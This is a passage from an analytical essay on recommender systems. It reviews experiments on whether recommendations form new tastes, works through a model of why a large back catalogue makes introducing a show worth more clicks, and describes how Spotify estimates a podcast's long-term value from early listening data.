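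Porcaro and colleagues chose the genre themselves, electronic music, and recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not listen to it very often. The study lasted twelve weeks, with four weeks of listening in the middle. On each weekday of those four weeks, participants heard a three-minute mix of four tracks. One group heard a different kind of electronic music each day, while the other heard only trance. The main measure was openness, scored from 0 to 5 by how often a person would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music.

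Among the 94 people in the analysis, openness rose slightly by the end of the listening phase (p = .05), with no clear difference between the groups. Participants also did a timed sorting task, meant to detect associations they might not report. Their associations with the names of electronic genres became more neutral, whereas mere exposure should have made them more positive. However, the mixes had no genre labels, so participants may not have connected the names with what they had heard.

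Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, but they weren't paid extra to do so. A median of 15 people opened it in the varied group and 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group seemed to like the music somewhat less. Some participants opened playlists after the sessions they disliked most, so a recommender that counted those visits as signs of liking would have been wrong.

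This study is better suited than the Spotify one to detecting taste formation, because it exposed every participant to the music repeatedly and asked about their attitudes. But it too lacked a group that heard no electronic music, and answering a questionnaire about a genre six times in twelve weeks could by itself make people say they are more open to it.

In a third music study, *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025), Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues from Delft University of Technology and the music video company XITE tested whether people take to a new genre more readily when they approach it gradually. Participants picked 20 songs they liked and an unfamiliar target genre, then heard 120 recommendations in six batches over at most two weeks. The direct group heard songs from the target genre throughout. Two other groups started near their existing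 tastes and moved towards the genre along chains of similar songs. For one of these two groups, the system also used participants' likes and dislikes to choose among the chains.

Only 21 people finished the experiment, in groups of six, eight and seven. On a seven-point scale, their final affinity for the target genre averaged 4.87 in the two gradual groups combined and 1.94 in the direct group. The gradual groups also liked 34% of the target-genre songs they received, compared with 12% in the direct group. Using feedback appeared to help a little more, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

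The mere exposure rule that Curmei and colleagues modelled predicts the largest gain in liking for the direct group, which heard the most songs from the target genre. That group's affinity did start out higher, but it soon fell, while the gradual groups' affinity climbed. Preference discovery could easily explain the fall, since people may have expected to enjoy the genre and then found that its typical songs did not suit them. Boredom could explain it too, and six people are too few to rule out much. The gradual groups' higher affinity need not be taste formation, since the gradual sequence may have led them to the parts of the genre they would have liked anyway.

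Participants in the Spotify and Delft studies had also asked to explore something new, which our listener never did. Alves tested a less voluntary form of exploration with 1,064 users of a book recommendation app. Steering people towards genres outside their preferences led them to add more books from those genres to their reading lists. It could also make the recommendations seem less relevant, which lowered users' satisfaction and their intention to use the app again. Adding a book to a list shows that someone was interested in it, but not that they read or enjoyed it.

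### When the recommender has changed too

Suppose the podcast listener tries the first episode in October out of curiosity. The app records the play and starts filling the home screen with history programmes. By January the listener plays history most evenings because that is what the app offers. Their tastes and expectations might not have changed since October, but their click log would look just like that of someone who had come to love history.

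The main confound in experiments on working platforms is that later behaviour can change because the user changed, because the recommender's model of the user changed, or because each responded to the other. This could have affected the Spotify genre study, because participants who used the playlists to find more music most commonly did so through Spotify's own recommendations based on the playlist's contents. Porcaro and colleagues avoided the problem by preparing every mix in advance and putting the optional playlists on YouTube, so that Spotify's algorithms would not pick up the new listening. The MovieLens experiment also largely avoided it, since a change in the model of a user would affect that user's films in all three sets.

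Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, separated the confounded effects in an experiment at Meta. They added exploratory videos to Facebook Watch, a video service with more than 1.25 billion monthly viewers. To find creators who were new to a user but likely to appeal, their system followed links between creators with overlapping audiences. It then tried a few of these creators and favoured those whose videos the user engaged with. Exploratory videos made up about 6% of what users in the relevant groups saw.

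The researchers divided users into four groups according to whether they received exploratory videos and whether their ordinary recommender had trained on data from such videos. To keep the two models comparable, they removed an equal amount of other data from the training set that included exploratory videos. Their main outcome was "strong creator connections", meaning that a user had engaged with the same creator at least a set number of times within a set period. Meta did not disclose the number or the period. After four weeks, the other three groups compared as follows with the group that had neither the videos nor the additional training data.

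| Group | Strong creator connections | Strong connections with new creators | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | +0.55% | +0.11% | −0.53% |
| Training on exploration data only | No significant change | No significant change | +0.28% |
| Both | +3.50% | +0.85% | No significant change |

The videos-only group gives the best estimate of the effect of introductions when the recommender learns little from them. Connections rose by 0.55% while overall engagement fell by 0.53%, presumably because the exploratory videos displaced others that users were more likely to watch. The rise in connections is not a pure measure of change in the user, because the exploration system kept returning to creators who had been well received and so may have produced some of the connections within its own 6% of the feed.

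With both conditions in place, connections rose by 3.50%, far more than the sum of the separate effects, so most of the gain depended on the ordinary recommender learning from the introductions. The experiment measures how much the system's follow-up contributes to new viewing habits, but not how much people's preferences changed. People in the videos-only group may have developed just as many new interests but had less opportunity to act on them. For example, a viewer who has come to like a new cookery channel will see few more of its videos if the feed doesn't supply them.

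The result for new creators is also a reason for caution. Strong connections with new creators rose by 0.85%, while all strong connections rose by 3.50%. Because the first group is a subset of the second, it can account for at most about a quarter of the overall rise. Some of the rest may involve creators whom users first saw earlier in the test and who no longer counted as new. The remainder would be stronger ties to creators whom users already watched before the test.

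The experiment provides little evidence about the three kinds of change. A user who engages repeatedly with a new creator must have become aware of that creator, and has probably learned how much they like the videos. But the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the first four videos made them like the fifth more.

### A campaign that outlasted itself

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a Chinese short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Between 29 April and 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. It did this only for a randomly chosen treatment group, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until a person had received one such video. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from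 the control group.

The treatment changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall than the control group. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks afterwards, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

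Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender relearning what users like. In their account, the system had underestimated how much some users would like celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it never collected the data to correct its mistake. The campaign would then have served as accidental system exploration, supplying that data and leading the system to change its recommendations.

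To test the idea, they split the number of videos that a person plays in a category into two factors:

$$\text{played}=\text{recommended}\times\frac{\text{played}}{\text{recommended}}$$

Luo and colleagues treat the number of items recommended as the system's contribution and the fraction of those played as the user's. After the campaign, recommendations shifted most towards categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content in people's feeds beforehand. The fraction played rose in almost every category, but the rise had no clear relation to how often the category had appeared with celebrity content. They argue that it should have been largest in the categories that appeared with celebrity content most often if the campaign had worked as an advertisement for celebrities. They also found no change in the viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, so a general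 increase in attachment to the platform seems less likely.

Relearning is a plausible explanation, especially since the effect persisted long after a single short video. But the argument requires the two factors to separate changes in the user neatly from changes in the system, and either kind of change can move both factors. If people had come to want more entertainment, they would have watched more of it, and the recommender would have recommended more in response. A better model could also raise the fraction played by choosing better videos within each category, which is how Luo and colleagues explain that rise.

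The results by category don't fit the relearning account perfectly either. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's recommendations rose by 3.9%, while that of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. The recommender also uses the time of day to score videos, so people who had started staying up later could have received a different mix even if the model's estimates of their preferences had not changed. The largest increases in celebrity recommendations were among users who had previously received a moderate amount, as the relearning account predicts, but the differences between user groups were not statistically significant.

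Luo and colleagues inferred the relearning from feeds and behaviour; they did not compare the model's representations of users before and after the campaign. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a change in the users themselves. When the campaign ended, the platform could have tested this by restoring the pre-campaign profiles of a random half of the treatment group. If the relearning explanation is right, extra night use should have fallen much faster in that half than in the other half.

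### How long a new taste lasts

None of these studies shows what happens to a new taste once recommendations stop. The campaign study followed people for two months, but the recommender was active throughout, so continued use is not evidence of a lasting taste. The same is true of Spotify's podcast tests, because the app could still recommend the show. The Delft study took its last measurement with the last batch of songs, and the genre study on Spotify ended while the playlists were still in people's accounts.

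Porcaro and colleagues asked their participants about electronic music again a month after the daily mixes had ended. Openness was no longer significantly above its starting level (p = .16), and they concluded that the influence of exposure decays rapidly. The data don't establish this, because a p-value can rise from .05 to .16 with very little change in the underlying scores, and the median was 4 out of 5 at every point they compared. In the varied group, the share of people scoring at least 3 rose from 73% before the study to 86% a month after the mixes ended. In the trance group, it rose from 76% to 82%.

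The final survey also gives some evidence against a rapid decline in openness. Looking back, participants rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.1 out of 5 before the study, 3.4 during it and 3.7 afterwards. These recollections are weak evidence, since people who have spent weeks on a study may feel that it ought to have changed them. But if the new openness had mostly disappeared within a month, it is surprising that participants reported that their appreciation had kept rising.

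A longer follow-up could also show whether a new taste fades, as Curmei and colleagues' model predicts for tastes formed by exposure. To test this with the history podcast, researchers would need to introduce it to a random group of listeners, stop recommending it after a few weeks, and freeze the app's profiles of those listeners. Months later, the researchers could check who still looked for the show without a prompt, and offer everyone the same unfamiliar episode to see who enjoyed it more.

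## Why a large back catalogue makes an introduction worth more clicks

Suppose the audio app has one banner to fill. It can show the listener their usual comedy show, which they would click with probability 0.30, or the first episode of the history podcast, which they have never heard of and would click with probability 0.08. These probabilities are illustrative. Myopic training favours comedy because the listener is almost four times as likely to click it. Long-horizon training also counts the history episodes the listener might play afterwards, so it favours history if there are enough of them.

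### The click value of an introduction

After each history episode, the app offers the next one, and the listener takes it with probability *q* = 0.9. They stop when they first decline an episode or when the *N* further episodes run out. They play the first further episode with probability *q*, the second with probability *q*², and so on. A listener who tries the show therefore plays, on average, this many more episodes:

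$$q+q^2+\dots+q^N=\frac{q(1-q^N)}{1-q}$$

If the chance of the first click is *p* = 0.08, the introduction is worth *p* × (1 + this sum) clicks. With three further episodes, the sum is 2.44 and the introduction is worth 0.275 clicks, slightly less than comedy's 0.30. A fourth raises its value to 0.328, so the introduction is worth more than comedy once *N* reaches 4. With 100 further episodes, it is worth 0.80.

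Spotify has used a formula of the same form. To score a podcast that a user has never tried, Maystre and colleagues multiplied the predicted chance of a first listen by one plus the number of later days on which they expected the user to return to the show. They compared this score with the usual click prediction in a one-week test of the home-screen banner. Among users for whom the tested methods did not all pick the same show, the new score produced fewer first listens but 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans do not explain the increase.

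The test confirms that the shows people are most likely to try can differ from the ones they stay with. It does not show that introductions work better than familiar items, because every method tested recommended something the user had never played. It also does not separate the effect of a large archive from other reasons listeners return.

### Subtracting the clicks that history displaces

The calculation so far overstates the gain. Each later banner that offers a history episode could have offered something familiar and earned 0.30 clicks. While the listener is still following the series, giving the banner to history therefore adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 clicks, not 0.9. Writing *f* for the familiar item's click probability, the net value of the introduction is

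$$V_N=p\left[1+(q-f)\,\frac{1-q^N}{1-q}\right]$$

Once the listener gives up or the episodes run out, the banner goes back to familiar items and earns 0.30 as before.

| Further episodes, *N* | Later clicks if the listener tries the show | Value before subtraction | Value after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 0.328 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 0.375 | 0.277 |
| 6 | 4.22 | 0.417 | 0.305 |
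| 100 | 9.00 | 0.800 | 0.560 |

The introduction is now worth more clicks than the familiar comedy item only if there are at least six further episodes to hear. With 100 further episodes, it is still worth nearly twice as many clicks as the comedy, even though 92% of listeners ignore it.

As the archive grows, the net value approaches a ceiling of *p*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*), or 0.56 here. The first 22 further episodes supply 90% of the possible later clicks, so an archive of 300 is worth hardly more than one of 50. A very large archive matters most for shows that people seldom abandon. At *q* = 0.99, the introduction is worth 1.2 clicks with 22 further episodes, 3.6 with 100 and 5.3 with 300. At *q* = 0.8, even an endless archive gives only 0.28, which is less than comedy gives.

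### Changing the assumptions

Time limits how much of an archive a listener can use. Someone who plays one episode a week will get through about eight more in 60 days. If the recommender counts only those 60 days, the introduction is worth 0.35 whether the archive has eight episodes or 800.

Limited time can also increase displacement. Suppose the listener always plays something for an hour each evening, and uses search if the banner is unappealing. History episodes then replace other listening one for one, and the app gains nothing overall. A recommender credited only for banner clicks would still score higher, because clicks would move from the search page to the banner.

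Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that Spotify's formula leaves out this kind of substitution, but their nine-week test gives some idea of its size. They used the long-term score to rank a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts on the home screen. Listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2% over the first six weeks, and total podcast listening was 1.7% higher in the eighth week. The new shows therefore did not simply replace other podcasts, though they may have replaced some music.

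*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for video from an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers. Some stayed on an old version of the recommender for 60 days while the others received each improvement. The improvements raised total viewing, so they did more than shift viewing from one title to another. Because the experiment tested many changes together, it does not isolate the effect of introductions.

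Discounting can remove the advantage of a large archive. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per slot, as in the product recommender mentioned earlier, the introduction needs 17 further episodes to beat comedy, and even an endless archive makes it worth only 0.307. With the news recommender's γ of 0.4, an endless archive makes it worth only 0.11, so comedy is always the better choice. With one slot a day and a γ of 59/60, seven further episodes are enough.

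An introduction also adds less value if the listener would have found the series without it. Suppose half the people who take up the podcast from the banner would soon have found it through a friend or a search. The net value of introducing a series with 100 further episodes then falls from 0.56 to 0.28, below comedy's 0.30. The two options are equal when about 46% would have found it anyway.

The real figure seems to be much lower for unfamiliar podcasts. Maystre and colleagues chose recommendations for a comparison group but never displayed them. People in that group were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as people who saw the recommendation. Correcting for this would reduce the introduction's value to about 0.50. The correction is much larger for a show someone already plays regularly, because many of those listens would happen without a banner, so the familiar comedy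 show is credited with little future listening.

New episodes can supply later clicks even if a series has no old ones. A new weekly show will release about eight episodes in 60 days, as many as our one-a-week listener could play from an archive, so introducing it is also worth about 0.35 if the listener stays equally interested between releases. Introducing a new daily show is worth close to the ceiling of 0.56. The value depends on how many episodes become available within the recommender's horizon, though an archive is available as soon as the listener wants more.

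Data on new podcasts suggest that *q* = 0.9 may be generous. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) examined 400 shows that had recently appeared on Spotify, using 8.77 million records of what people did after first trying one. For the median show, listeners came back on an average of 3.4 of the next 59 days. A quarter of the shows averaged below 2.6 days and a quarter above 4.6. If each return day counts as one click, the introduction in the example needs about 4.1 return days to beat comedy after displacement, so the median show would fall short and one at the upper quartile would pass. The comparison is rough, because someone may play several episodes in a day and these shows had little time to build an archive on Spotify.

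A recommender can also introduce a whole genre, which has far more to offer than any one series. But liking a medieval history podcast gives a listener more reason to play its next episode than to try a different medieval history podcast. In the Delft experiment, people who went straight into an unfamiliar genre liked few of its songs. If a listener has a 0.8 chance of clicking on each new history show and loses interest after the first refusal, an endless supply of history shows is worth less than comedy.

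Interest in a genre can survive a few disappointing shows, though, so if it lasts long enough it can be worth more clicks than a gripping series, even when it makes little difference on any one evening. Suppose a listener who takes to history doesn't follow a chain of episodes but becomes slightly more likely to click on whatever the app offers, because the app now has more subjects to choose from. If the click probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the introduction breaks even after 28 later slots. After 200, it is worth 1.68 clicks, three times the maximum for the single series.

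### Interests with more to click on

Suppose listeners are equally likely to try two history series and equally likely to continue them at each step, but one has three further episodes and the other has 100. After accounting for displacement, introducing the short series is worth 0.21 clicks and introducing the long one is worth 0.56. Comedy is worth 0.30, so a recommender choosing by this formula shows the long series over comedy but never shows the short one.

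Improving the short series may not be enough. Even if everyone who starts it finishes it, introducing it is worth 0.08 × (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 0.25 clicks. That is less than comedy and less than half the value of a long series that loses a tenth of its audience at every episode. At its original completion rate, the short series would need a first-click probability of 0.21 instead of 0.08 to match the long one.

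In the formula, enjoyment and benefit affect the score only through clicks, and a short series can produce only a few clicks however good it is. A four-part course on managing debt may be the most valuable thing a person hears all year, but it can get at most four clicks from them. Interests that people pursue away from the app can also produce few clicks. A video that gets someone interested in gardening may lead to fewer clicks than a daily gossip show, because the new gardener may spend the next fine weekend outdoors.

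A large archive can also be worth more to the listener. If each history episode gives a pleasant hour that the listener would otherwise have spent on something duller, 100 episodes are better than three. The bias arises when the benefit to the listener does not grow in proportion to the number of clicks. An evening of excellent drama can be worth more than a month of mildly entertaining talk, but a recommender trained on clicks will tend to recommend the talk because it produces more of them.

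Companies can weaken the bias by changing the reward. Maystre and colleagues tested a version of their score that multiplies the chance of a first listen by the square root of the expected number of return days. In the example, the long history series produces 3.7 times as many later clicks as the short one, but taking square roots cuts this ratio to 1.9. They also point out that a reward with diminishing returns for repeated use of the same item favours listening to many items over extreme use of one. Either change would make the recommender give less weight to the size of a series' back catalogue, but neither measures how much the listener benefits from the series.

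### Evidence that discovery sells old stock

Hendricks and Sorensen (2009), in *Information and the Skewness of Music Sales*, studied how the release of a new album affected sales of the artist's earlier ones. They had weekly US sales for 355 artists who released their first albums between 1993 and 2002, so the mechanism predates streaming; people then mostly discovered music on the radio and bought it in shops. To estimate how a first album would have sold without a second, they compared its sales with those of first albums by artists who had not yet released another.

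A second album raised weekly sales of the first by about 40% to 55%. The increase began about four weeks before the release, when promotion and radio play were already under way, and lasted for months. Hendricks and Sorensen followed sales for longer and found that the effect sometimes faded but never turned negative, as it should have if the new album had merely led people to buy the old one sooner. A third album raised sales of both earlier ones, so an artist with more earlier albums had more to gain from each new release.

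The effect depended heavily on whether the new album was a hit, defined as selling at least 250,000 copies in its first year. When a hit followed a non-hit, sales of the older album rose by 148.5% over 39 weeks. When a non-hit followed a hit, sales of the older album rose by only 7.2%. A new hit reaches many people who do not know the artist. A non-hit that follows a hit has less effect because it reaches few such people, and most potential buyers of the older album have already heard of it.

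Hendricks and Sorensen concluded that a change in awareness was the easiest explanation. They also found that the percentage increase in sales was about 10 points smaller in an artist's home city, where more people already knew the artist. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because albums sold more than twice as well in the home city, so the increase in the number of copies sold there was probably larger. They could not rule out a change in tastes, since hearing a new album may also make people enjoy the old one more. The cause makes little difference to the value of an introduction, because either way the new album led to sales of the old one that would not otherwise have happened.

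Streaming services provide more recent examples, though without comparison groups. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026), from a company that tracks entertainment use, found that viewing of the first season of the hospital drama *The Pitt* had declined by the summer of 2025, then surged in December as the second season approached. Some viewers were presumably discovering the show and others refreshing their memories. The report also found that US streams of the Red Hot Chili Peppers rose by 11% in the week Netflix released a documentary about the band. The documentary must have reached many existing fans as well as new ones.

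### How much streaming is back catalogue

The music industry calls any recording more than 18 months old "catalogue", even if the listener is new to the artist. Most music streaming is catalogue by that definition. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counted 1.4 trillion US audio streams in 2025, of which 334 billion, or 24%, were of newer music. Ingham calculated in *Scared Hitless?* that 2025 was the first year in which catalogue exceeded three-quarters of US audio streams. In Québec, songs from the past 18 months account for 28% of streams, according to Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Growth of music streaming slows*.

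Much of this catalogue is fairly recent. Among the 500,000 most-streamed tracks in the United States in 2025, releases from the 2020s accounted for 48% of streams and those from before 2000 for about 12%. The share of older music also varies by genre. In the first half of 2026, tracks more than five years old made up 75% of rock streams but only about 40% of streams in the category Luminate calls world music.

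Older material matters in film and television too. Luminate estimates that major US streaming services offer about 19,000 library titles and 7,000 originals, and that viewers spend nearly four times as many hours on the library titles as on the originals. That is roughly one and a half times as many hours per title. "Library" here includes new series from broadcast networks as well as old ones, so the figures don't measure back catalogue alone.

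None of these totals measures how much old material people are discovering. A Luminate survey comes closer. US television viewers estimated that they spent 31% of their viewing time at home rewatching shows more than a year old and 27% watching shows of that age they had not seen before. But the 27% includes later episodes of series that people had been following for years, and shows they found without a recommender.

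## Why the value of an introduction is easy to learn from data

Introducing the history podcast is worthwhile only if enough of the people who try it keep listening. So far we have assumed that a listener goes on to the next episode with probability *q* = 0.9. A working recommender has to estimate such figures from its records, for tens of thousands of shows and many kinds of listener. If the benefit of an introduction can't be estimated from those records, long-horizon training has no basis for favouring the podcast.

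A recommender could also raise our listener's later clicks by changing their general outlook, for example by making them angrier about politics and so more likely to click on political shows of every kind. There is a good argument that the gain from an introduction is much easier to learn:

1. The later clicks fall on the introduced show itself, so the system knows where to look for them.
2. They are frequent, so a few dozen listeners can be enough to distinguish a show that people return to from one they drop.
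3. They recur across many users. Thousands of people start the same show, and the habits of the first thousand help to predict those of the next.
4. The system can credit them to the first exposure, because few people would have started the show without it.
5. A recommender trained on later engagement can therefore estimate what an introduction is worth from a modest amount of data.

A change of outlook has none of these advantages. If a run of interviews makes the listener angrier about politics, the extra clicks may be spread over fifty shows, with a barely noticeable rise in each. The same interviews may bore a second listener and calm a third. And if the change took twenty interviews over three months, it is unclear how much of it to attribute to the seventh.

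The second premise depends on how many episodes a show has, since a new listener to a three-episode show has only two left after the first. Many shows have more. *Software Engineering Podcasts* (2026) found a median of 34 episodes among 216 software engineering shows, with a range from 3 to 2,093.

### How many users a comparison needs

A rule of thumb from statistics gives a sense of the difference. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether two recommendations lead to different amounts of some later behaviour. If σ² is the variance of that behaviour among users and δ is the true difference between the two averages, each group needs about this many users:

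$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 16 comes from the usual standards for such tests, which are a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ. Meeting them requires δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, so *n* must be about $2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2/\delta^2$, or roughly $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$.

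The numbers in the following table are invented.

| What the experimenter compares | Difference, δ | Standard deviation, σ | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which people return to a show after starting it | 6 days | 10 days | about 45 |
| Total listening after a change of outlook | 1 minute | 1,000 minutes | 16 million |

The six-day difference is 0.6 standard deviations and the one-minute difference is 0.001, which is 600 times smaller. Because the rule squares this ratio, detecting the one-minute difference takes about 360,000 times as many users.

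The first row roughly matches the earlier example of two history series. People who tried the series with three further episodes played 2.4 of them on average, while people who tried the one with 100 played 9, a difference of 6.6. The standard deviation for the longer series is about 9.5. A large archive therefore makes an introduction easier to evaluate as well as more valuable. But the 45 users are people who start the show, so if 8% of those who see it start it, the app has to show each series to about 560 people.

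The result in the second row depends heavily on the assumed effect of one minute. If a change of outlook added 100 minutes of listening, 1,600 users per group would be enough. But a single recommendation seldom changes anyone's outlook that much, and a recommender has to compare thousands of possible recommendations rather than just two.

### How Spotify's system estimates the value of a show

The podcast system that Maystre and colleagues describe relies on all four advantages. Its engineers hypothesized that recommendations matter in the long run largely because they help people form habits with particular shows. They then divided the problem into parts they could estimate separately.

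The first part is the ordinary click model, which predicts the chance that a user will play a show if the app recommends it. The engineers did not change this model.

The second part is a record of each user's history with each show. Every day the system updates a number *z*, using ℓ = 1 if the user played the show that day and ℓ = 0 if not:

$$z_{t+1}=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_t$$

With α at 0.9, a first play raises *z* from 0 to 0.1. A day without the show lowers it to 0.09, and another play raises it to 0.181. The system keeps several such numbers, each with a different α. Some fade quickly and others slowly, so together they can distinguish a burst of listening last week from a steady habit that ended a month ago.

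The third part predicts what Maystre and colleagues call "stickiness", the number of days in the next 60 on which the user will come back to the show. Each user already has a vector of tastes *u*. The engineers gave each show *a* a new vector $\theta_a$ and took the match between the two as the prediction:

$$\text{predicted return days}=u^{\top}\theta_a$$

To estimate the show's vector $\theta_a$, the researchers took everyone who had first played the show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days on which each person had returned. They then chose the vector that minimized the squared errors in predicting those counts. They also pulled the estimates for obscure shows towards a typical value. If there were only two tastes, history and comedy, a user with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and a show with scores of 6 and 1 would give a prediction of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 return days.

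The system combines the parts by asking what difference the recommendation makes. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the chances that the user plays the show today with and without the recommendation, and let $D_1$ and $D_0$ be the return days to expect if they do and don't play it. Leaving out discounting, the value of the recommendation is

$$(p_1-p_0)\,(1+D_1-D_0)$$

For a show the user has never tried, the history record has only two relevant states, never played and played for the first time yesterday. Without the recommendation, the user is unlikely to find the show today or take it up later, so $p_0$ and $D_0$ are close to zero. Dropping them leaves the score used earlier to value a large back catalogue, which is the chance of a first listen multiplied by the sum of one and the expected return days. For a show the user already plays, all four quantities matter, and the system must estimate how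 much listening would have happened anyway. Introductions are simpler, which is partly why Spotify tested them first.

The stickiness model can use far more data than a model of banner clicks because it includes data from people who found the show anywhere in the app, including through search. For the median show in the banner test, the estimate used data from about 7,000 such people. If return days had a standard deviation of 10, as in the invented example, an average over 7,000 people would have a standard error of only 0.12 days.

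Pooling these people assumes that someone who finds a show through a banner will behave like someone with the same tastes who searched for it. This may not hold, since searching takes effort and suggests a stronger interest. But in the banner test, the model's predictions of return days matched the observed values almost perfectly. This supports the third premise, at least for the shows tested, which were Spotify originals picked by editors.

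### What the live tests found

The banner test's 81% rise in listening applies only to the 63% of users for whom the choice of method could make a difference. For the other 37%, all the methods picked the same show, partly because editors had chosen as few as three candidates in some of the twelve markets. Among the 63%, the number of days with the recommended show rose by 32%. Total minutes rose more than that, so these users also averaged about 37% more minutes on each day they listened.

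The longer test, on a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts, also measured "lasting discoveries", meaning shows that a user had found within the past six weeks and played on at least three days for at least two hours in total. The number of users with at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. The effect on total listening took weeks to develop, so a company that stopped the test early might have concluded that the new method did little.

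These results show the estimates were good enough to improve the choice of introductions. But an introduction's score also includes listening that later recommendations prompt, so the prediction is specific to Spotify and could be wrong for an app that seldom reminds people of what they have started.

### When the measure includes everything

Maystre and colleagues also tested how much they gained by concentrating on the recommended show. They compare the general problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. For the demonstration, they reused the banner test and tried to measure the difference between the old and new methods in three ways:

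- The broadest measure counted every minute of podcast listening over 60 days.
- A narrower one counted only minutes with the recommended show.
- The structured estimate multiplied the share of people who tried the recommended show by the average listening of 7,000 people who had started shows picked by the same method.

Even 2.56 million users were too few to distinguish the two methods with the broadest measure, although other evidence showed that the new method was better. That measure's standard error was more than 350 times that of the structured estimate. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the broadest measure would need more than 120,000 times as much data to detect a difference of the same size.

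This figure may overstate the practical advantage of the structure. It counts the randomised recommendations but not the 7,000 earlier records for each method. The comparison also requires the estimates to measure the same thing, which they do only if a recommendation leaves the rest of a person's listening unchanged. If the history podcast replaces another podcast minute for minute, there is no gain, but the structured estimate will still show one with high precision. Even so, the experiment was an easy case for the broadest measure because it compared only two methods, while a working system must choose among thousands of shows for each kind of user.

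*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with system exploration at Google. It reports that ordinary tests of exploration often find no change in engagement, or a loss, and so miss benefits that take a long time to appear. One reason is that both groups get videos from the same collection. If exploration helps a new video become popular, the control group can see it too.

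Su and colleagues split both the users and the videos on a large short-video platform into groups, so that each group of users saw only its own share of the videos. In the group with exploration, 58.5% more videos received over 1,000 positive responses within a week of losing their extra exposure. In a separate four-week experiment, withholding a random part of the collection from users reduced the number of daily visitors who seemed satisfied, and the loss grew over time.

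Together, the experiments suggest that exploration benefits users by increasing the supply of videos worth recommending. The evidence is indirect, because removing random videos is not exactly the opposite of adding explored ones. Showing that exploration as a whole was worthwhile took two special experiments on one of the world's largest platforms, and repeating this for each recommendation would be infeasible. A way around this problem, also used in these experiments, is to measure an intermediate quantity that responds more clearly than the final outcome, in this case the number of successful videos.

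### Predicting the sixtieth day from the tenth

Counting return days over a 60-day period takes 60 days. Spotify's first stickiness model therefore had no completed counts for new shows and gave them all the same default value. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald and colleagues reduced the wait by using each listener's record as it grows. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in a longer paper of the same name.

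They represent that record as a list $Y_u$ of 60 entries, each 1 if person *u* played the show that day and 0 if not. A show has its own list $\theta_a$ of average values for the 60 days, and the model assumes

$$\theta_a\sim N(\mu,\Sigma),\qquad Y_u\mid\theta_a\sim N(\theta_a,V)$$

Here μ is the usual pattern among earlier shows, and Σ describes how shows differ from that pattern and how their early days relate to their later ones. *V* describes how individual listeners vary around a show's average. The engineers estimate all three from shows with complete records. For a new show, the system starts with the usual pattern and revises its estimate of all 60 days after each new day of data.

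Suppose earlier shows averaged 1 return day in the first ten days and 3.5 by the end, and each additional early return day went with 3 more return days overall. A new show that averages 1.5 return days in its first ten days would be predicted to total 5. With only a handful of listeners, the estimate would move just part of the way from 3.5 to 5, because a few enthusiasts could account for the good start.

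Zhang and colleagues prove that early data reduce an upper bound on the expected loss from recommending the wrong shows. The data multiply the bound by $e^{-I}$, where *I* measures the information that they add about a show's final average beyond what complete records already provide. The bound stays the same if *I* is 0 and falls to about 37% of its previous value if *I* is 1.

The researchers estimated the usual pattern from 200 Spotify shows that appeared in late 2021 and used it to predict the results of 200 others from early 2022. With ten days of data, the predictions were fairly accurate. In simulations based on the same Spotify records, a recommender using this method did almost as well as one that could see all 60 days of data immediately.

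The value of an introduction is easy to learn only if the system also has records of what people do later. In the simulations, a recommender that looked only at whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices and never caught up. This fits Maystre and colleagues' finding that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stay with. First clicks, and even second ones, are poor evidence of what an introduction is worth.

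The researchers also replaced the pattern from earlier shows with a starting assumption that carried almost no information, and the method then did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. A show's first ten days are informative only to a system that has data on the outcomes of many other shows. The third premise therefore covers similarities between shows as well as between users, and learning would be much harder for a new service with few complete records.

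Spotify also tested the method for two months on the shelf of unfamiliar podcasts, in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group used the earlier system, which waited 60 days. For recently released shows, the number of people who tried a show per display rose by nearly 30%, and later listening per display rose by more than 50%. The app displayed recent shows about as often as before, so the improvement came from choosing better among them and matching them to the right people. Across the whole shelf, minutes of later listening per display rose by more than 10%, although slightly fewer people tried the shows. The tested version learned from the data produced by its ordinary recommendations and users' own searches, without deliberate system exploration.

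### Predicting the first click is harder

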